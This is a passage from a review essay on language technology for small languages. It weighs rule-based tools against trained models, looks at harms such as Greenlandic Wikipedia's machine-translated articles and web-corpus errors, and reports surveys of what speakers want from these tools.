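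| With pairs made by Apertium | 36.3 | 15.5 |
| With pairs made by both | 38.9 | 11.3 |

Apertium's pairs helped more than the neural model's, even on familiar text, where Apertium was the weaker translator. Aulamo and colleagues suggest that the rules contain general knowledge of the language that the small collection lacked. The news results come from only two articles, so their exact scores mean little. But the gains on familiar text are large, so a community that already has a rule-based translator has good reason to keep it when it starts training models.

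Many languages have no such translator. Apertium's dictionary for Võro and Estonian has 161 entries, and the one for Livonian and Finnish has 37. Neurotõlge, a neural translation project, already covers Võro and Livonian. Pirinen and colleagues report that it scores 30.6 BLEU from Estonian into Võro and 24.2 into Livonian. They call these scores poor, but a dictionary with 37 entries is too small to translate with at all. Neurotõlge scored far higher from Finnish into Inari Sámi, at 67.3, and from Norwegian into South Sámi, at 60.8. Scores that high can mean that the test sentences closely resemble the training text, but they still suggest that a trained translator is possible for a language with few speakers.

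### Giving a language model a grammar book

Hand-written material can also go straight into a language model's prompt. Tanzer and colleagues tried this with Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no text online. They gave several models material from a grammar book, a word list and a small set of translated sentences, then asked them to translate new sentences. The best model scores were 44.7 chrF into English and 45.8 into Kalamang. A person who had learned Kalamang from the same material scored 51.6 and 57.0. Google later put the whole grammar book in a prompt for its Gemini model and reported results close to the human learner's.

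Aycock and colleagues tested whether a language model given a Kalamang grammar book benefits from the explanations of the rules or from the example sentences with translations. Nearly all of the improvement came from the examples, although earlier results had seemed to show that a model could read a grammar and apply it. The researchers got similar results for Nepali and Guarani. After some extra training on the Kalamang sentences, an ordinary translation model did about as well as the language model with the book.

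The explanations were more useful for other tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or labelling the parts of its words. If a community mainly wants translation, these experiments favour spending scarce time on translated sentences rather than descriptions of grammar. They don't count against rule-based translators like Apertium, because a program carries out Apertium's rules exactly, whereas a language model has to work out how to apply an explanation written for human readers.

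*Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs* (2025), which tests language models on invented languages, also discusses the Kalamang work. It suggests improving translation into a small language, usually the harder direction, by writing rules that first rearrange the English sentence to match that language's structure. The model would then have less grammar to work out.

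### Splitting words along their grammar

Developers usually split words for a language model by how often strings of letters occur. This works badly for words like Luganda *obunaabayamba*, "that will help them", which contains a marker that agrees with an earlier noun (*-bu-*), a future marker (*-naa-*), "them" (*-ba-*) and the verb "help" (*-yamb-*). If the pieces cut across these parts, the same verb may appear as a different string in each new form, and the model may need more text to learn that it is one verb.

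This would explain why models could learn from less text when words were split into their parts, in the experiments that Helm, Bella and colleagues cite. A hand-written analyser can identify those parts, so this is another way rules can help a trained model.

*VerChol* (2026) uses a grammar-based method to split Tamil words, reducing the average word from 3.52 pieces to 1.86. A model that can process a fixed number of pieces at once could then take in about 89 per cent more Tamil text. *VerChol* gives this gain as 47 per cent, but that is the reduction in pieces. The paper measures the shorter sequences, but its further claim that a model would learn more from the same amount of Tamil rests on an argument about how word parts recur.

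Grammar may also matter less than the amount of text. In *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy*, Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues (2025) asked six models to form the plurals of invented words, such as *sottle*, in English, Spanish, Greek and Catalan. They conclude that accuracy followed the size of the language community more closely than the complexity of the grammar. But both explanations predict that English comes first and Spanish second, and they differ only on whether Greek or Catalan comes third. The researchers also used the number of speakers as a stand-in for the amount of training text, which they admit is imperfect for Catalan. All four are European languages with a good deal of text, so the study can't show whether the result holds for languages with very little.

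### Small models for one language

Two proposals from 2026 try to avoid dependence on large multilingual models. In *Pearl-Chat*, Kambale and Sankara (2026) trained a chatbot for Luganda, which has more than 10 million speakers in Uganda. The model has 8.5 million parameters, a tiny fraction of a large model's, and training took less than four minutes. They estimate that roughly half of the training text came from the Bible.

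Pearl-Chat has its own word splitter, trained on Luganda. It split a ten-word sentence into 16 pieces, compared with 31 to 34 for the splitters of Gemma, GPT-4o and Llama 3, but one sentence is a very small test. The splitter also chooses pieces by frequency. For example, it keeps *obunaa-* as one piece, although it contains three grammatical parts. The result therefore supports training a splitter on the right language, but not building one from a grammar.

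Kambale and Sankara report that Pearl-Chat had a BLEU score of 0.94 out of 1 on six questions kept out of training. The chatbot gave exactly the expected answer to five, including a full sentence explaining that it is a computer program that helps people in Luganda. A model this small would be unlikely to produce that sentence word for word unless it had seen something very similar in training. These results show little about how Pearl-Chat would handle an ordinary conversation. Kambale and Sankara also didn't put the same questions to a larger model.

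The second proposal has no measured results yet. *Towards Model as a Library* (Fendji, 2026) describes software that would let people fill in forms by voice, offline and in their own language. Speakers would record about five to ten examples of each expected answer, such as the name of a crop. A shared trained model would convert each recording into a list of numbers, and the software would store the average for each answer. When a farmer answered a question, the software would choose the expected answer with the closest average, or reject the response if none was close enough.

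This design combines a trained model with a vocabulary that speakers choose and record. A field worker could add a local crop variety in minutes without retraining the model. The software could only output words in the vocabulary, but it could still pick the wrong one, which would matter on a health form. Spoken numbers are also a problem because nobody can record every possible quantity in advance.

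Fendji estimates from published tests of similar software that the models would take up 46 to 202 kilobytes and respond within 20 to 60 milliseconds on an Android phone. He has not measured how often the system would recognise a word correctly, so its accuracy cannot yet be compared with that of a general speech recogniser.

### Using AI to write the rules

Rule-based analysers would be much more attractive if AI could write most of the rules. *VerChol* proposes generating analysers automatically from machine-readable grammars, and predicts that this would cut the work for each language from weeks to hours. This forecast applies only to languages whose grammar someone has already put into that form.

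*Towards Corpus-Grounded Agentic LLMs for Multilingual Grammatical Analysis* (2025) describes UDagent, a prototype that uses GPT-5 to write code that searches a collection of grammatically labelled sentences. A linguist can ask, for instance, whether a language usually puts the verb before the object, and get an answer based on those sentences. UDagent could save time in writing a grammar, but it doesn't produce an analyser. It also needs labelled sentences, which are partly made by hand. For Karelian and Livvi, developers created them with GiellaLT's analysers and then corrected them by hand.

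GiellaLT's testing method should suit AI agents that write code. Its developers keep lists of correct word forms and test an analyser against them whenever they change it. The Kven list has 10,557 forms and the Veps list has 392. An AI agent could write a rule, run the test, see which forms came out wrong and try again. Correct forms would then be the scarce contribution, and any confident speaker could provide them without learning to program. Pirinen and colleagues suggest collecting them in schools, where each student would fill in the forms of a few words and a teacher would check them.

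### Where each method does better

The results depend on how much of a sentence a program has to analyse and on whether somebody can produce realistic training examples. Trained models did well at repairing split compounds, because the task mostly involves neighbouring words and an analyser can create thousands of example errors. Hand-written rules worked much better for agreement, because it can depend on the whole sentence and the example errors used for training were often not errors.

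In translation, a model trained on about 25,000 sentence pairs beat hand-written rules on familiar kinds of text, but not on news. With fewer pairs, rules look better still if an analyser and a large bilingual dictionary already exist. If they don't, a community would have to wait for somebody to write them, and a mediocre trained translator may be the only one available. North Sámi is unusually favourable to rules because it has two decades of hand-written resources, which most languages of its size lack. It also has about 39 million words of collected text, so it is a poor guide to languages with almost no writing.

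These experiments don't fairly compare hand-written rules with trained models for several other uses. They don't test both methods on spelling correction in the same text, or measure whether dictionary users find a word faster with an analyser or a language model. Conversation is almost entirely outside the scope of hand-written rules. It is also unclear which method produces better tools for the same amount of work, because none of the studies gave two teams the same number of hours and compared what they built. A useful trial would make this comparison for a language with no existing tools, let both teams use current AI, and ask speakers who write the language to judge the results on text neither team had seen.

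## Effects observed after release in small languages

Pirinen and Wiechetek avoided translating into North Sámi because they feared that poor machine translations would fill the web. Something similar happened to the Wikipedia edition in Greenlandic, another small Arctic language.

### The closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, and translation programs let people produce articles within minutes in languages they can't read. According to Eurac Research's *Greenland*, which draws on a 2025 report by MIT Technology Review, non-speakers had filled much of the Greenlandic edition this way. The articles contained grammatical errors, meaningless words and absurd claims. Kenneth Wehr, who tried to rescue the site, found that many pages looked like Greenlandic only to people who didn't know the language.

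On 12 September 2025 Wikimedia's Language Committee, which oversees the opening and closing of editions, agreed to close the Greenlandic Wikipedia. In *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* (2025), a committee member explains that most articles were short or unintelligible, and that machine-made text was often nonsense that could misrepresent the language. This text came first from experimental Greenlandic translation tools and later from AI tools such as Google Translate. The committee gave no percentage, and "most" includes very short articles as well as unintelligible ones, so the share written by machines is uncertain.

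The committee had other reasons too. Greenlandic has roughly 60,000 speakers, but only one or two Greenlanders had contributed over two decades, and the edition had hardly grown in five years. People in Greenland also seemed to dislike the project. The only active administrator, who had academic expertise in Greenlandic, was left to find and delete the nonsense. The edition had never had a working community of editors for AI translation to drive out, but AI translation made it easy for outsiders to fill the gap.

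The Greenlandic Wikipedia closed on 27 September 2025 and was still closed in December 2026. The committee planned to move any remaining content to the Incubator, where volunteers develop test editions, so the edition could return if enough speakers wanted it. An edition can succeed by this route, as one in Nawat, an Indigenous language of El Salvador, did. Global Voices' *Nawat language now has its own Wikipedia* (2026) reports that the Nawat edition was approved in January 2026 after 16 years in the Incubator, once a community group had revived it. By December it had 266 articles and 16 active users. One contributor is a woman in Morocco who learned Nawat through online classes, so outsiders can help a small edition if they learn the language.

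Blame for bad articles is hard to divide between the tools and the people using them. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* describes contributors paid to translate existing articles with AI. In some translations, the AI swapped sources, added unsourced sentences or included paragraphs based on unrelated material, and the contributors published these errors. Wikipedia's editors responded with new policies and restricted several of the contributors. An edition can only respond like this if it has editors who read what others add, and the Greenlandic edition had one such editor.

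### From bad articles to worse models

Bad articles could also damage later AI systems. Developers train models on Wikipedia because it is free and easy to download, and many small languages have little other text online. A model trained on faulty articles may learn their mistakes, and people may then use it to write more articles.

Good evidence supports the first two steps. The Greenlandic Wikipedia filled up with machine translations, and developers train on Wikipedia. WikiMatrix, for example, is a dataset of 135 million sentence pairs in 85 languages, which its makers extracted from Wikipedia and used to train translation models. Closing an edition doesn't remove its text from copies developers have already made.

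Translated text can also make up a large part of a small edition. Zhu and Walker (2026), in *The AI Democratization Paradox*, found that translations made up 15 to 20 per cent of all articles in editions such as Lao, Punjabi and Hakka Chinese in 2017 and 2018. Editors are supposed to revise these drafts before publishing them, so the quality of these articles depends on how carefully they do it. The share of translations therefore doesn't measure how much of the text is bad.

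The last step, from faulty articles to worse models, is mostly an inference. A researcher could test it by training the same model twice, with and without the suspect pages, and asking speakers to compare the results. The effect would depend on what other text the model was trained on. For example, the Greenlandic newspaper Sermitsiaq has published all its articles in both Danish and Greenlandic since 1958, and a developer with access to that archive would need Wikipedia much less.

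Machine-made text doesn't always harm a model. Back-translation improved Aulamo and colleagues' Finnish-to-Sámi system, but people had written the Sámi sentences it learned from. The faulty sentences on Greenlandic Wikipedia were in Greenlandic itself, so a model trained on them would learn to write the language from bad examples.

### Audits of text from the web

Wikipedia is only one source of training text, and a program that collects pages from the whole web can go wrong in more ways. In *Quality at a Glance*, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021) checked 205 corpora, each the portion of one of five public datasets for a single language or language pair. They recruited 51 volunteers, who between them knew about 70 languages well, and gave them up to 100 randomly chosen lines from each corpus.

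The table's averages weight every language equally, except in the last column, where languages with more text count for more. OSCAR and mC4 contain text in single languages, so they have no translations to check.

| Dataset | Corpora checked | Correct | Wrong translation | Wrong language | Not language | Correct, weighted by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCAligned | 65 | 29% | 29% | 9% | 31% | 54% |
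| ParaCrawl | 21 | 76% | 19% | 3% | 1% | 83% |
| WikiMatrix | 20 | 24% | 68% | 6% | 2% | 51% |
| OSCAR | 51 | 87% | – | 6% | 7% | 99% |
| mC4 | 48 | 72% | – | 16% | 11% | 93% |

In 15 of the 205 corpora, the volunteers found no correct sentences. In 87, or 42 per cent, they found fewer than half of the sentences correct. One pair in the Kongo corpus matched the English "A map of the arrondissements of Paris" with a Kongo sentence stating that Paris is the capital of France. In another pair, the Kurdish translation of "organic peanut butter" was a row of unreadable symbols.

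The last column helps explain how developers could miss the problem. Weighted by size, 93 per cent of the sentences in mC4 were correct, because the data for large languages was mostly fine. Developers also tended to judge a dataset by how well models trained on it performed, and they tested those models mainly in larger languages. Google used mC4 to train mT5, one of the models for which Bella and colleagues calculated a bias score.

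These percentages are rough. They don't describe the datasets as a whole, because Kreutzer and colleagues deliberately included the smallest corpora, where they expected problems. A sample of 100 lines can also miss a little good text. If 3 per cent of a corpus were correct, about one sample in 20 would contain no correct lines. But the team told volunteers to be forgiving, so the true quality may be lower than the table shows.

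WikiMatrix had the lowest quality of the five datasets in the audit, mainly because the matching program had paired sentences with different meanings. Only about 8 per cent of its pairs had text in the wrong language or text that wasn't language. The audit therefore doesn't confirm that bad Wikipedia articles are making training data worse.

Most of the faults were easy to find. Volunteers needed less than two minutes to check a corpus with nothing in the right language, and at most about two hours to check well-formed text in a language they didn't know. Any organisation that can afford to train a large model could run these checks. The audit is therefore a strong criticism of how developers collected the data, but it gives little reason to abandon training in favour of handwritten resources. Greenlandic Wikipedia is a harder problem because its articles looked right to outsiders. A volunteer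 with a dictionary might have passed many of them, and only someone who read Greenlandic well could reliably have rejected them.

Newer collections cover more languages and use better programs to identify them. FineWeb2 covers more than a thousand languages and sets a separate confidence threshold for each. But *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026), which concerns the Slovak part of FineWeb2, notes that collections built this way remain exposed to errors in language identification. It turns an audit into tests that a program can repeat, though people who know the language have to supply them. *HPLT 3.0* (2025), which describes another large collection, reports that extracting text and labelling its language are often harder for lower-resource languages, and that programs also struggle to tell closely related languages apart. It calls judging the quality of so much text in hundreds of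 languages "an impossible proposition". The project publishes samples and a report for each language so that users can inspect the data themselves. The 2021 percentages are too old to serve as error rates for these collections.

### Translation errors in asylum cases

At least one documented case supports Helm and colleagues' concern about asylum claims. *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims* (2023), published by the technology news site Rest of World, describes a Pashto-speaking woman who had fled Afghanistan. She told interviewers that she had gone through a particular event alone, but her written statement seemed to place other people there with her. A US court rejected her claim because the accounts didn't match. Uma Mirkhail, a translator of Afghan languages, reviewed the documents and found that an automatic translation tool had changed "I" to "we".

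This case is fairly strong evidence that a small translation error can have a terrible consequence. Mirkhail could read the original, the error was specific, and it accounts for the contradiction that the judge relied on. But it is one case, reported through the translator who found the mistake, and we can't tell from it how often such errors happen. Correct machine translations rarely make the news, and some errors may go unnoticed because an applicant who reads no English can't check the English version of her own statement.

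Human translators make mistakes too. Researchers could test whether machines make more by having both translate the same statements and asking bilingual lawyers to mark errors that might affect a claim, without telling them which translations were done by machine. Whoever submitted the woman's statement also shares responsibility, because a Pashto speaker could have caught the error in a few minutes. A dictionary of culturally specific words would not have helped, since both languages have words for "I" and "we". Pashto has tens of millions of speakers, so the case is better evidence about the use of unchecked translation in court than about the smallest languages.

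### What Wikipedia gained from machine translation

Zhu and Walker provide unusually good evidence of a benefit because their study had a comparison group. Since 2015 Wikipedia has offered editors a tool that shows an article beside a draft translation for them to correct. The drafts originally came from Yandex, a Russian company's translator, and Apertium, the rule-based platform. Wikimedia added Google Translate for 78 of the 132 editions in the study in January 2019, and for 12 more by August 2020. The other 42 were in languages Google didn't yet support.

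Zhu and Walker used these 42 editions, along with earlier activity in all 132, to estimate how many articles editors would have translated without Google Translate. The two groups had followed similar trends before 2019, which makes the comparison more credible. They estimate that Google Translate added 71.2 translated articles per edition per month, an increase of 139 per cent, which implies a rise from about 51 to about 122. The extra articles attracted an estimated 12.3 million views over two years, or roughly 85 each. Editors also translated biographies of women at twice the rate expected from the existing articles.

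The gains were uneven. The largest editions gained three to four times as much as middle-sized ones and more than ten times as much as the smallest, and there was little effect in sub-Saharan Africa. Zhu and Walker argue that an edition can make use of better translation only if it has active editors, existing articles and readers. English articles also rose from 68 to 81 per cent of those that editors chose to translate. Smaller editions were therefore getting more of their new material from the English one, which is the kind of growth that Helm and colleagues call scalable diversity.

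Zhu and Walker conclude that quality did not suffer, but their measures are weak for small languages. One is a score that a program calculates from an article's structure, without evaluating what the text says. The other is how often editors deleted translated articles. Few deletions probably mean that the articles are acceptable in a busy edition, but in one like the Greenlandic edition they might only mean that nobody has read them. Zhu and Walker also left out editions with fewer than 20 translations and those with sudden spikes that suggested bots or organised campaigns. These exclusions make sense for estimating the tool's normal effect, but they remove the sort of edition where unchecked text is most likely to accumulate.

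The study also has some bearing on whether hand-built tools suit people better. When Google Translate arrived, editors quickly took it up and used Apertium and Yandex less. The share of articles they translated without any machine help fell from about 20 per cent to less than 10. Many editors evidently found a large trained system more useful than the alternatives. However, most of this activity was in bigger languages, and Apertium supports relatively few language pairs. The editors' choice is evidence against a general preference for handwritten tools, but much weaker evidence against co-design.

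### Benefits in other services

AI translation has had a better reception at the newspaper Sermitsiaq than on Greenlandic Wikipedia. Polar Journal's *Greenlandic AI translator inspires small languages around the world* (2024) reports that the company Media Catch built the newspaper a translator for Danish and Greenlandic. Masaana Egede of Sermitsiaq was happy with it, and the paper kept all four of its human translators. This is a satisfied customer's account and includes no figures for time saved or errors made. AI translation may work better at the newspaper because professionals are there to correct the output.

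Demand for such a translation tool is likely to extend well beyond one newspaper. Greenland's government must by law publish its texts in both Greenlandic and Danish, and it spends heavily on translation. Yet legal documents are often in Danish, according to Eurac Research, which also says that inconsistent translation causes misunderstandings. A reliable tool could help with both problems, but an unreliable one would cause more misunderstandings.

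Better translation could also make it easier to deceive people. Polar Journal has reported on a University of Greenland study of disinformation. Foreign governments could now use AI to translate such material into Greenlandic. The known example of disinformation is a forged letter from 2019, in which a Greenlandic minister appeared to ask a US senator for help with an independence referendum. No similar attempt has come to light since, so for now this is a risk that researchers foresee rather than an observed harm.

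In health, farming and public services, the number of people using a tool is a poor substitute for evidence that it helped them. A proper trial of Meta's recogniser in Nigerian clinics, for instance, would introduce it in randomly chosen clinics and compare their medical records and treatment with those of the others. Where people also know a trade language, the trial should include a third group using a tool in that language, to show whether any benefit came from supporting the local language or simply from having the software.

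Even a tool that works may not reach the people who need it most. In *Structural Silence*, Roy and Roy (2026) examine AI teaching tools for Bengali, which has more than 240 million native speakers. They cite an experiment in which students learning to program did better when taught in both Tamil and English than in English alone. This supports giving explanations in a student's own language, but doesn't show how well an AI tutor would provide them. They also cite official figures for Bangladesh, where only 9.2 per cent of households own a computer, and 36.5 per cent of people in rural areas use the internet, compared with 71.4 per cent in towns and cities. An evaluation that recruits people through an app would leave out most of the rural population, and could show excellent results for a service that never reached them. Roy and Roy recommend designing tools to work offline from the start.

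## Surveys of what speakers want

Researchers can also ask speakers what technology they want before anyone builds it. If speakers mainly ask for tools that dictionaries and rule sets can't provide, their answers count against the claim that hand-built resources suit local needs better. One of the largest recent surveys comes from Indonesia, where people speak more than 700 local languages alongside Indonesian, the national language.

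### The Indonesian survey

Al Kautsar, Susanto and colleagues surveyed speakers of local languages online between October and December 2024 for *What Do Indonesians Really Need from Language Technology?* (2025). They circulated the questionnaire through their professional networks, which included language teachers, universities, journalists and local-language groups, and raffled ten cash prizes. They kept the 811 of 861 responses that passed simple attention checks.

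The respondents came from 35 of the 38 provinces and spoke 70 languages, though 245 of them spoke Javanese and 105 Sundanese. About five in six had a university degree, a far higher share than in the general population.

Respondents rated the importance of six tools for their own language. Scores range from 0 (everyone called the tool "not important") to 1 (everyone called it "very important"). The last two columns show scores separately for people who had used that kind of tool in any language and those who hadn't.

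| Tool | All respondents | Had used one | Had never used one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.58 (11 people) |
| Translation | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.71 (58) |
| Grammar checker | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.61 (199) |
| Text read aloud | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.55 (222) |
| Speech recognition | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.56 (188) |
| Digital assistant | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.51 (169) |

Al Kautsar and colleagues conclude that Indonesians most need help overcoming language barriers, through search and translation. But the survey questions about both tools differed from the rest. The search engine question concerned their importance "for regional languages", whereas the questions about the bottom four tools concerned "your needs". A respondent could think a search engine would be good for Javanese without expecting to use it.

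For translation, respondents ticked the directions they considered important. Three or more ticks counted as "very important" and one or two as "important". Translation had no "not very important" option, so a respondent with mild interest who ticked one direction added more to its score than a "not very important" answer added to the score for speech recognition. The four tools with identical questions scored almost the same. The survey is better evidence of broad interest in all six tools than of how respondents would rank them.

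Of the 861 respondents, 72 per cent wanted translation from their language into Indonesian, 53 per cent wanted the reverse, and 48 per cent wanted translation between local languages. Some 43 per cent wanted translation from their language into a foreign one, but only 4 per cent wanted it from a foreign language into theirs. The 4 per cent figure is so far below the others that it needs checking. If it is correct, benchmarks for translation from English into local languages test something that few of these respondents wanted.

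The answers raise a problem for Bird's argument that developers should build translation and speech recognition for trade languages. Everyone who completed the questionnaire could read Indonesian, the trade language, but 72 to 76 per cent called each of the four lowest-ranked tools important for their own needs. Some may have answered out of loyalty to their language, since 78 per cent strongly agreed that they wanted regional languages to survive.

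About 93 per cent of respondents were enthusiastic about technology for their language, and 36 per cent were worried, though the strongest worry they could choose was "a little worried". Among people who thought that AI protects personal data badly, 45 per cent were worried, compared with 27 per cent of those who thought it protects data well enough. Only 11 per cent minded researchers using their public social media posts, but the answer option for people who didn't mind included the justification that the data was already public. About three-quarters knew that assistants can give wrong answers, but fewer than half regularly checked the answers.

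People in eastern Indonesia rated every tool higher than people in the west did. The gap was widest for digital assistants, which scored 0.74 in the east and 0.63 in the west. Speakers of languages that Al Kautsar and colleagues class as threatened were also more enthusiastic about the tools than speakers of stable ones. However, the threatened group includes languages that all generations still use and that Ethnologue, a catalogue of the world's languages, labels "vigorous".

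The 17 respondents who spoke languages classed as moribund gave low ratings to everything except search. Al Kautsar and colleagues suggest that such communities no longer see a practical use for their language. They cite an official's account of Beilel, whose few remaining speakers declined the government's help in reviving it. But 12 of the 17 spoke Hakka, a Chinese language with tens of millions of speakers, most of them outside Indonesia, so the group's answers are almost no evidence about languages that are close to disappearing.

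Surveys of African speakers provide much less evidence. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) describes a questionnaire in which most respondents had trouble finding anything online in their own languages. They mentioned Google Translate more than any other tool and often doubted its quality. The report doesn't give the number of respondents. MultiLingual's *ALCA's First Industry Report Finds 85% AI Adoption* covers African translation and language businesses, 70 per cent of which reported that AI had helped them. These businesses sell language services, so their answers can't substitute for their customers' answers.

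### Dialects and creoles

Speakers of German dialects are in a different position, because nearly all also read and write Standard German. For *What Do Dialect Speakers Want?* (2024), Blaschke, Purschke and colleagues surveyed 327 speakers of dialects and regional languages related to German, mostly in Germany. The favourite tool was a voice assistant that understands dialect, which 71 per cent considered useful, but only 48 per cent wanted it to answer in dialect. For chatbots the figures were 52 and 34 per cent. Several respondents worried that a machine would get their dialect wrong.

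*DialectLLM* (2026) reports a similar reaction among speakers of six dialects of English, who compared pairs of responses. One response in each pair had the strong dialect features of a user's message, and the other was toned down to suit an assistant. The speakers preferred the toned-down version in 53 to 99 per cent of pairs, depending on the dialect, and some commented that the stronger version was too informal for a machine.

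The least popular tool among the German speakers was a spelling or grammar checker, which 59 per cent opposed and 25 per cent supported. People wanted their writing to show exactly how they speak, and didn't want software changing it to an arbitrary standard. This weakens any general claim that hand-built tools suit people better, because checking spelling is one of the things handwritten rules do well. A rule-based checker can accept several dialect forms, as the Kven one does, but that would help only people who want their spelling checked.

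Attitudes varied with the social position of each variety. Speakers of Low German, which is officially recognised as a language and has several proposed spelling systems, were more favourable to spelling checkers and translation. In Switzerland, where people speak dialect in most situations and often keep Standard German for writing, 87 per cent of respondents wanted assistants that understand dialect. Blaschke and colleagues also cite earlier surveys of Breton, Basque, Karelian and Sardinian speakers, in which more people wanted spelling checkers and translation than didn't.

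Speakers of different creoles, which are languages that grew out of contact between several others, disagree about spelling checkers. For *What a Creole Wants, What a Creole Needs*, Lent, Ogueji and colleagues (2022) spoke to experts and surveyed 37 speakers found through Twitter and Reddit. Haitians mostly welcomed spelling checkers, but speakers of Nigerian Pidgin felt that such software would restrict how they write. Speech tools were the most popular overall.

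Lent and colleagues found that demand depended largely on how well people knew the local prestige language. Haitians, few of whom speak French, wanted a wide range of tools in Haitian Creole. Speakers of Hawaiian Pidgin nearly all know English well and struggled to think of a use for separate Pidgin software. They would rather have better English systems, such as navigation apps that understand their accent and can pronounce local street names.

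### Endangered and Indigenous languages

Liu, Hatcher and colleagues (2022), in *Not always about you*, argue that calling all these languages "low-resource" hides what their speakers need. They imagine three communities that each want speech recognition. Elephant has about 10 million native speakers, Ocelot has 500,000, and Coyote has a handful, most of them elderly.

Elephant collects 60 hours of recordings in less than a year and pays people online to transcribe them. Ocelot relies on a trusted professor, who already has 100 hours, and on students who speak the language. Both end up with speech recognisers that get fewer than 20 per cent of words wrong. Coyote records more slowly, to fit the elders' schedules and let them rest, and few learners know the language well enough to transcribe it. After five years the community has 16 hours, only six of them entirely in its own language, and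 its recogniser gets almost 40 per cent of words wrong.

The communities also want different things from the recogniser. Elephant wants people to be able to talk to their phones, while Coyote wants to document and teach its language. A poor recogniser may be good enough for this, because a learner can correct its drafts faster than transcribe from scratch. When a company offers help in return for the data, Elephant accepts, but Coyote refuses because a researcher has taken recordings away before. Liu and colleagues found that researchers mostly study communities like Elephant. Of 163 languages that conference abstracts described as low-resource, 61 per cent were widely spoken and well supported, and 15 per cent had few speakers and little support.

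They also surveyed 23 language teachers from four endangered-language communities in North America. Twenty-two thought that learning apps could be useful, 20 said the same of software that splits words into their parts, and 19 of speech recognition. It is easy to agree that something "could be" useful, so these totals don't establish priorities, and the teachers' comments are more informative. One teacher had learned to build new words from the way a dictionary showed word parts, which is good evidence that hand-built work can be useful. Another objected that speech recognition takes money away from communities and "doesn't create new speakers".

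The elders whom Liu and colleagues quote thought people most needed to meet and talk, which neither a dictionary nor an AI system can provide. One speaker of Karuk, a Californian language with about 25 speakers, wanted all of them to get together at least once a month.

Learners of Owens Valley Paiute, another Californian language, made more specific requests. Coleman (2025), in *Community Voices on Digital Tools for Owens Valley Paiute*, surveyed 36 community members and affiliates, most of them beginners. They were keen on language games, help building sentences, self-paced courses and translation tools. They also wanted the community to control whatever was produced. A small team could write the games, courses and sentence rules by hand, so these answers support the claim about local needs better than the Indonesian ones do.

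For *Ethical Considerations for Machine Translation of Indigenous Languages* (2023), Mager, Mager and colleagues questioned 22 activists, teachers and community leaders from peoples including the Maya, Nahua, Quechua and Zapotec, and interviewed two people in more depth. A large majority thought machine translation would benefit their language. They mentioned its use in hospitals, government offices and schools, and some hoped it would raise the language's status. Their main fear was poor quality, especially for cultural terms. One person warned that developers might try to standardise a language with many variants, which would be "a tremendous mistake".

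Several respondents also named things that machines shouldn't translate, including ceremonies, healers' songs and Western religion. Some communities use their language to keep meetings private, and machine translation could expose what they discuss. Because of the history of missionary translation, Mager and colleagues advise developers not to use the Bible without consulting the community, and to avoid it altogether in projects that cover too many languages for consultation. Following that advice would remove the main source of parallel text for many of the languages in Meta's systems.

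The group disagreed about who should own the data. The most common view, held by 29 per cent, was that the community should own it, but 17 per cent would have let the outside researchers own it. The group split almost evenly on whether to release an experimental translator, with about 12 in favour and 10 against. Supporters expected people to correct and improve it, while opponents feared that learners would pick up its mistakes.

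### Where speakers refuse AI

The clearest refusal comes from the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians in North Carolina. *Should AI be used with the Cherokee language?* (Davin, Dornburg and Francis, 2026) reports a survey of 91 people, including elders, speakers and learners, at a community celebration in June 2026. Opponents of using generative AI to teach Cherokee outnumbered supporters by four to one, across age groups and levels of experience with AI.

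The most common written objection was the environmental cost of data centres, which isn't specific to Cherokee. Others feared that AI would distort the language, or that companies would train on it and sell it back by subscription. One respondent proposed a model that the tribe would train itself and run on its own servers. This would meet the objection about ownership, and a small model would use less energy. It wouldn't satisfy the respondent who called it rude to use AI "when real, human speakers exist".

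People at Six Nations Polytechnic, an Indigenous college in Ontario, were less opposed but still wary. In *Community Grounded Perspectives on AI in Indigenous Language Learning*, the college describes a focus group and a survey of its Indigenous staff and students. They worried about accuracy, misuse of cultural knowledge and environmental damage. The college concludes that AI should at most supplement learning within the community. Participants also wanted help with pronunciation and short lessons on their phones that would fit around family duties. Software could provide both without generating any new Mohawk or Cayuga sentences, for instance by playing recordings of speakers.

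These groups answered different questions. The Cherokee respondents considered generative AI in teaching, where a machine might take over a role that belongs to elders. Mager and colleagues asked about translation, which can help someone communicate at a hospital. A community could reasonably want machine translation while refusing generative AI in teaching.

Reluctance also exists outside small communities. In every country covered by *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI* (2026), more than 20 per cent of participants thought generative AI should never represent some parts of their culture, and language was among the examples they gave. Participants also considered an inaccurate result more harmful than no result. This weakens the argument that a flawed tool is better than none, although participants were judging depictions of culture, not uses such as rough translations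 of the news.

### Wants by tool and situation

The table compares these answers. The Indonesian percentages are based on all 861 responses and, unless otherwise noted, show the share of people who called a tool important or very important.

| Tool | Large languages with little support (Indonesia) | Regional dialects (German) | Endangered and Indigenous languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 72% want it into Indonesian | 52% want it into Standard German, 25% into a foreign language | Most of 22 respondents across the Americas in favour; popular with Paiute learners |
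| Speech recognition | 74% | 61% for Standard German text, 58% for dialect text | 19 of 23 teachers say it could help; some object strongly |
| Spelling and grammar checkers | 75% | 25% in favour, 59% opposed | Not asked |
| Dictionaries | Not asked | Not asked | Not asked directly; one teacher learned from one |
| Keyboards | Not asked, but 42% say devices don't support their script | Not asked | Not asked |
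| Teaching material | 60% would use an assistant to help them learn | Not asked | 22 of 23 teachers favour learning apps; Paiute learners want games and courses |
| Chatbots and assistants | 72% | 71% want voice assistants that understand dialect, 48% want answers in it | Cherokee respondents four to one against generative AI in teaching |

The rows for dictionaries and keyboards are the emptiest. Keyboards matter because people can't easily write a language online if their phone lacks its letters. Stanford HAI, a research institute, reports that mainstream devices and software don't support more than 6,000 languages, and says a language needs keyboards and an encoded script before anyone can collect AI data for it. Yet the researchers mostly asked about tools AI laboratories work on. Respondents could rate only what was on the list, so high scores for translation don't mean people would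 choose it over a good dictionary.

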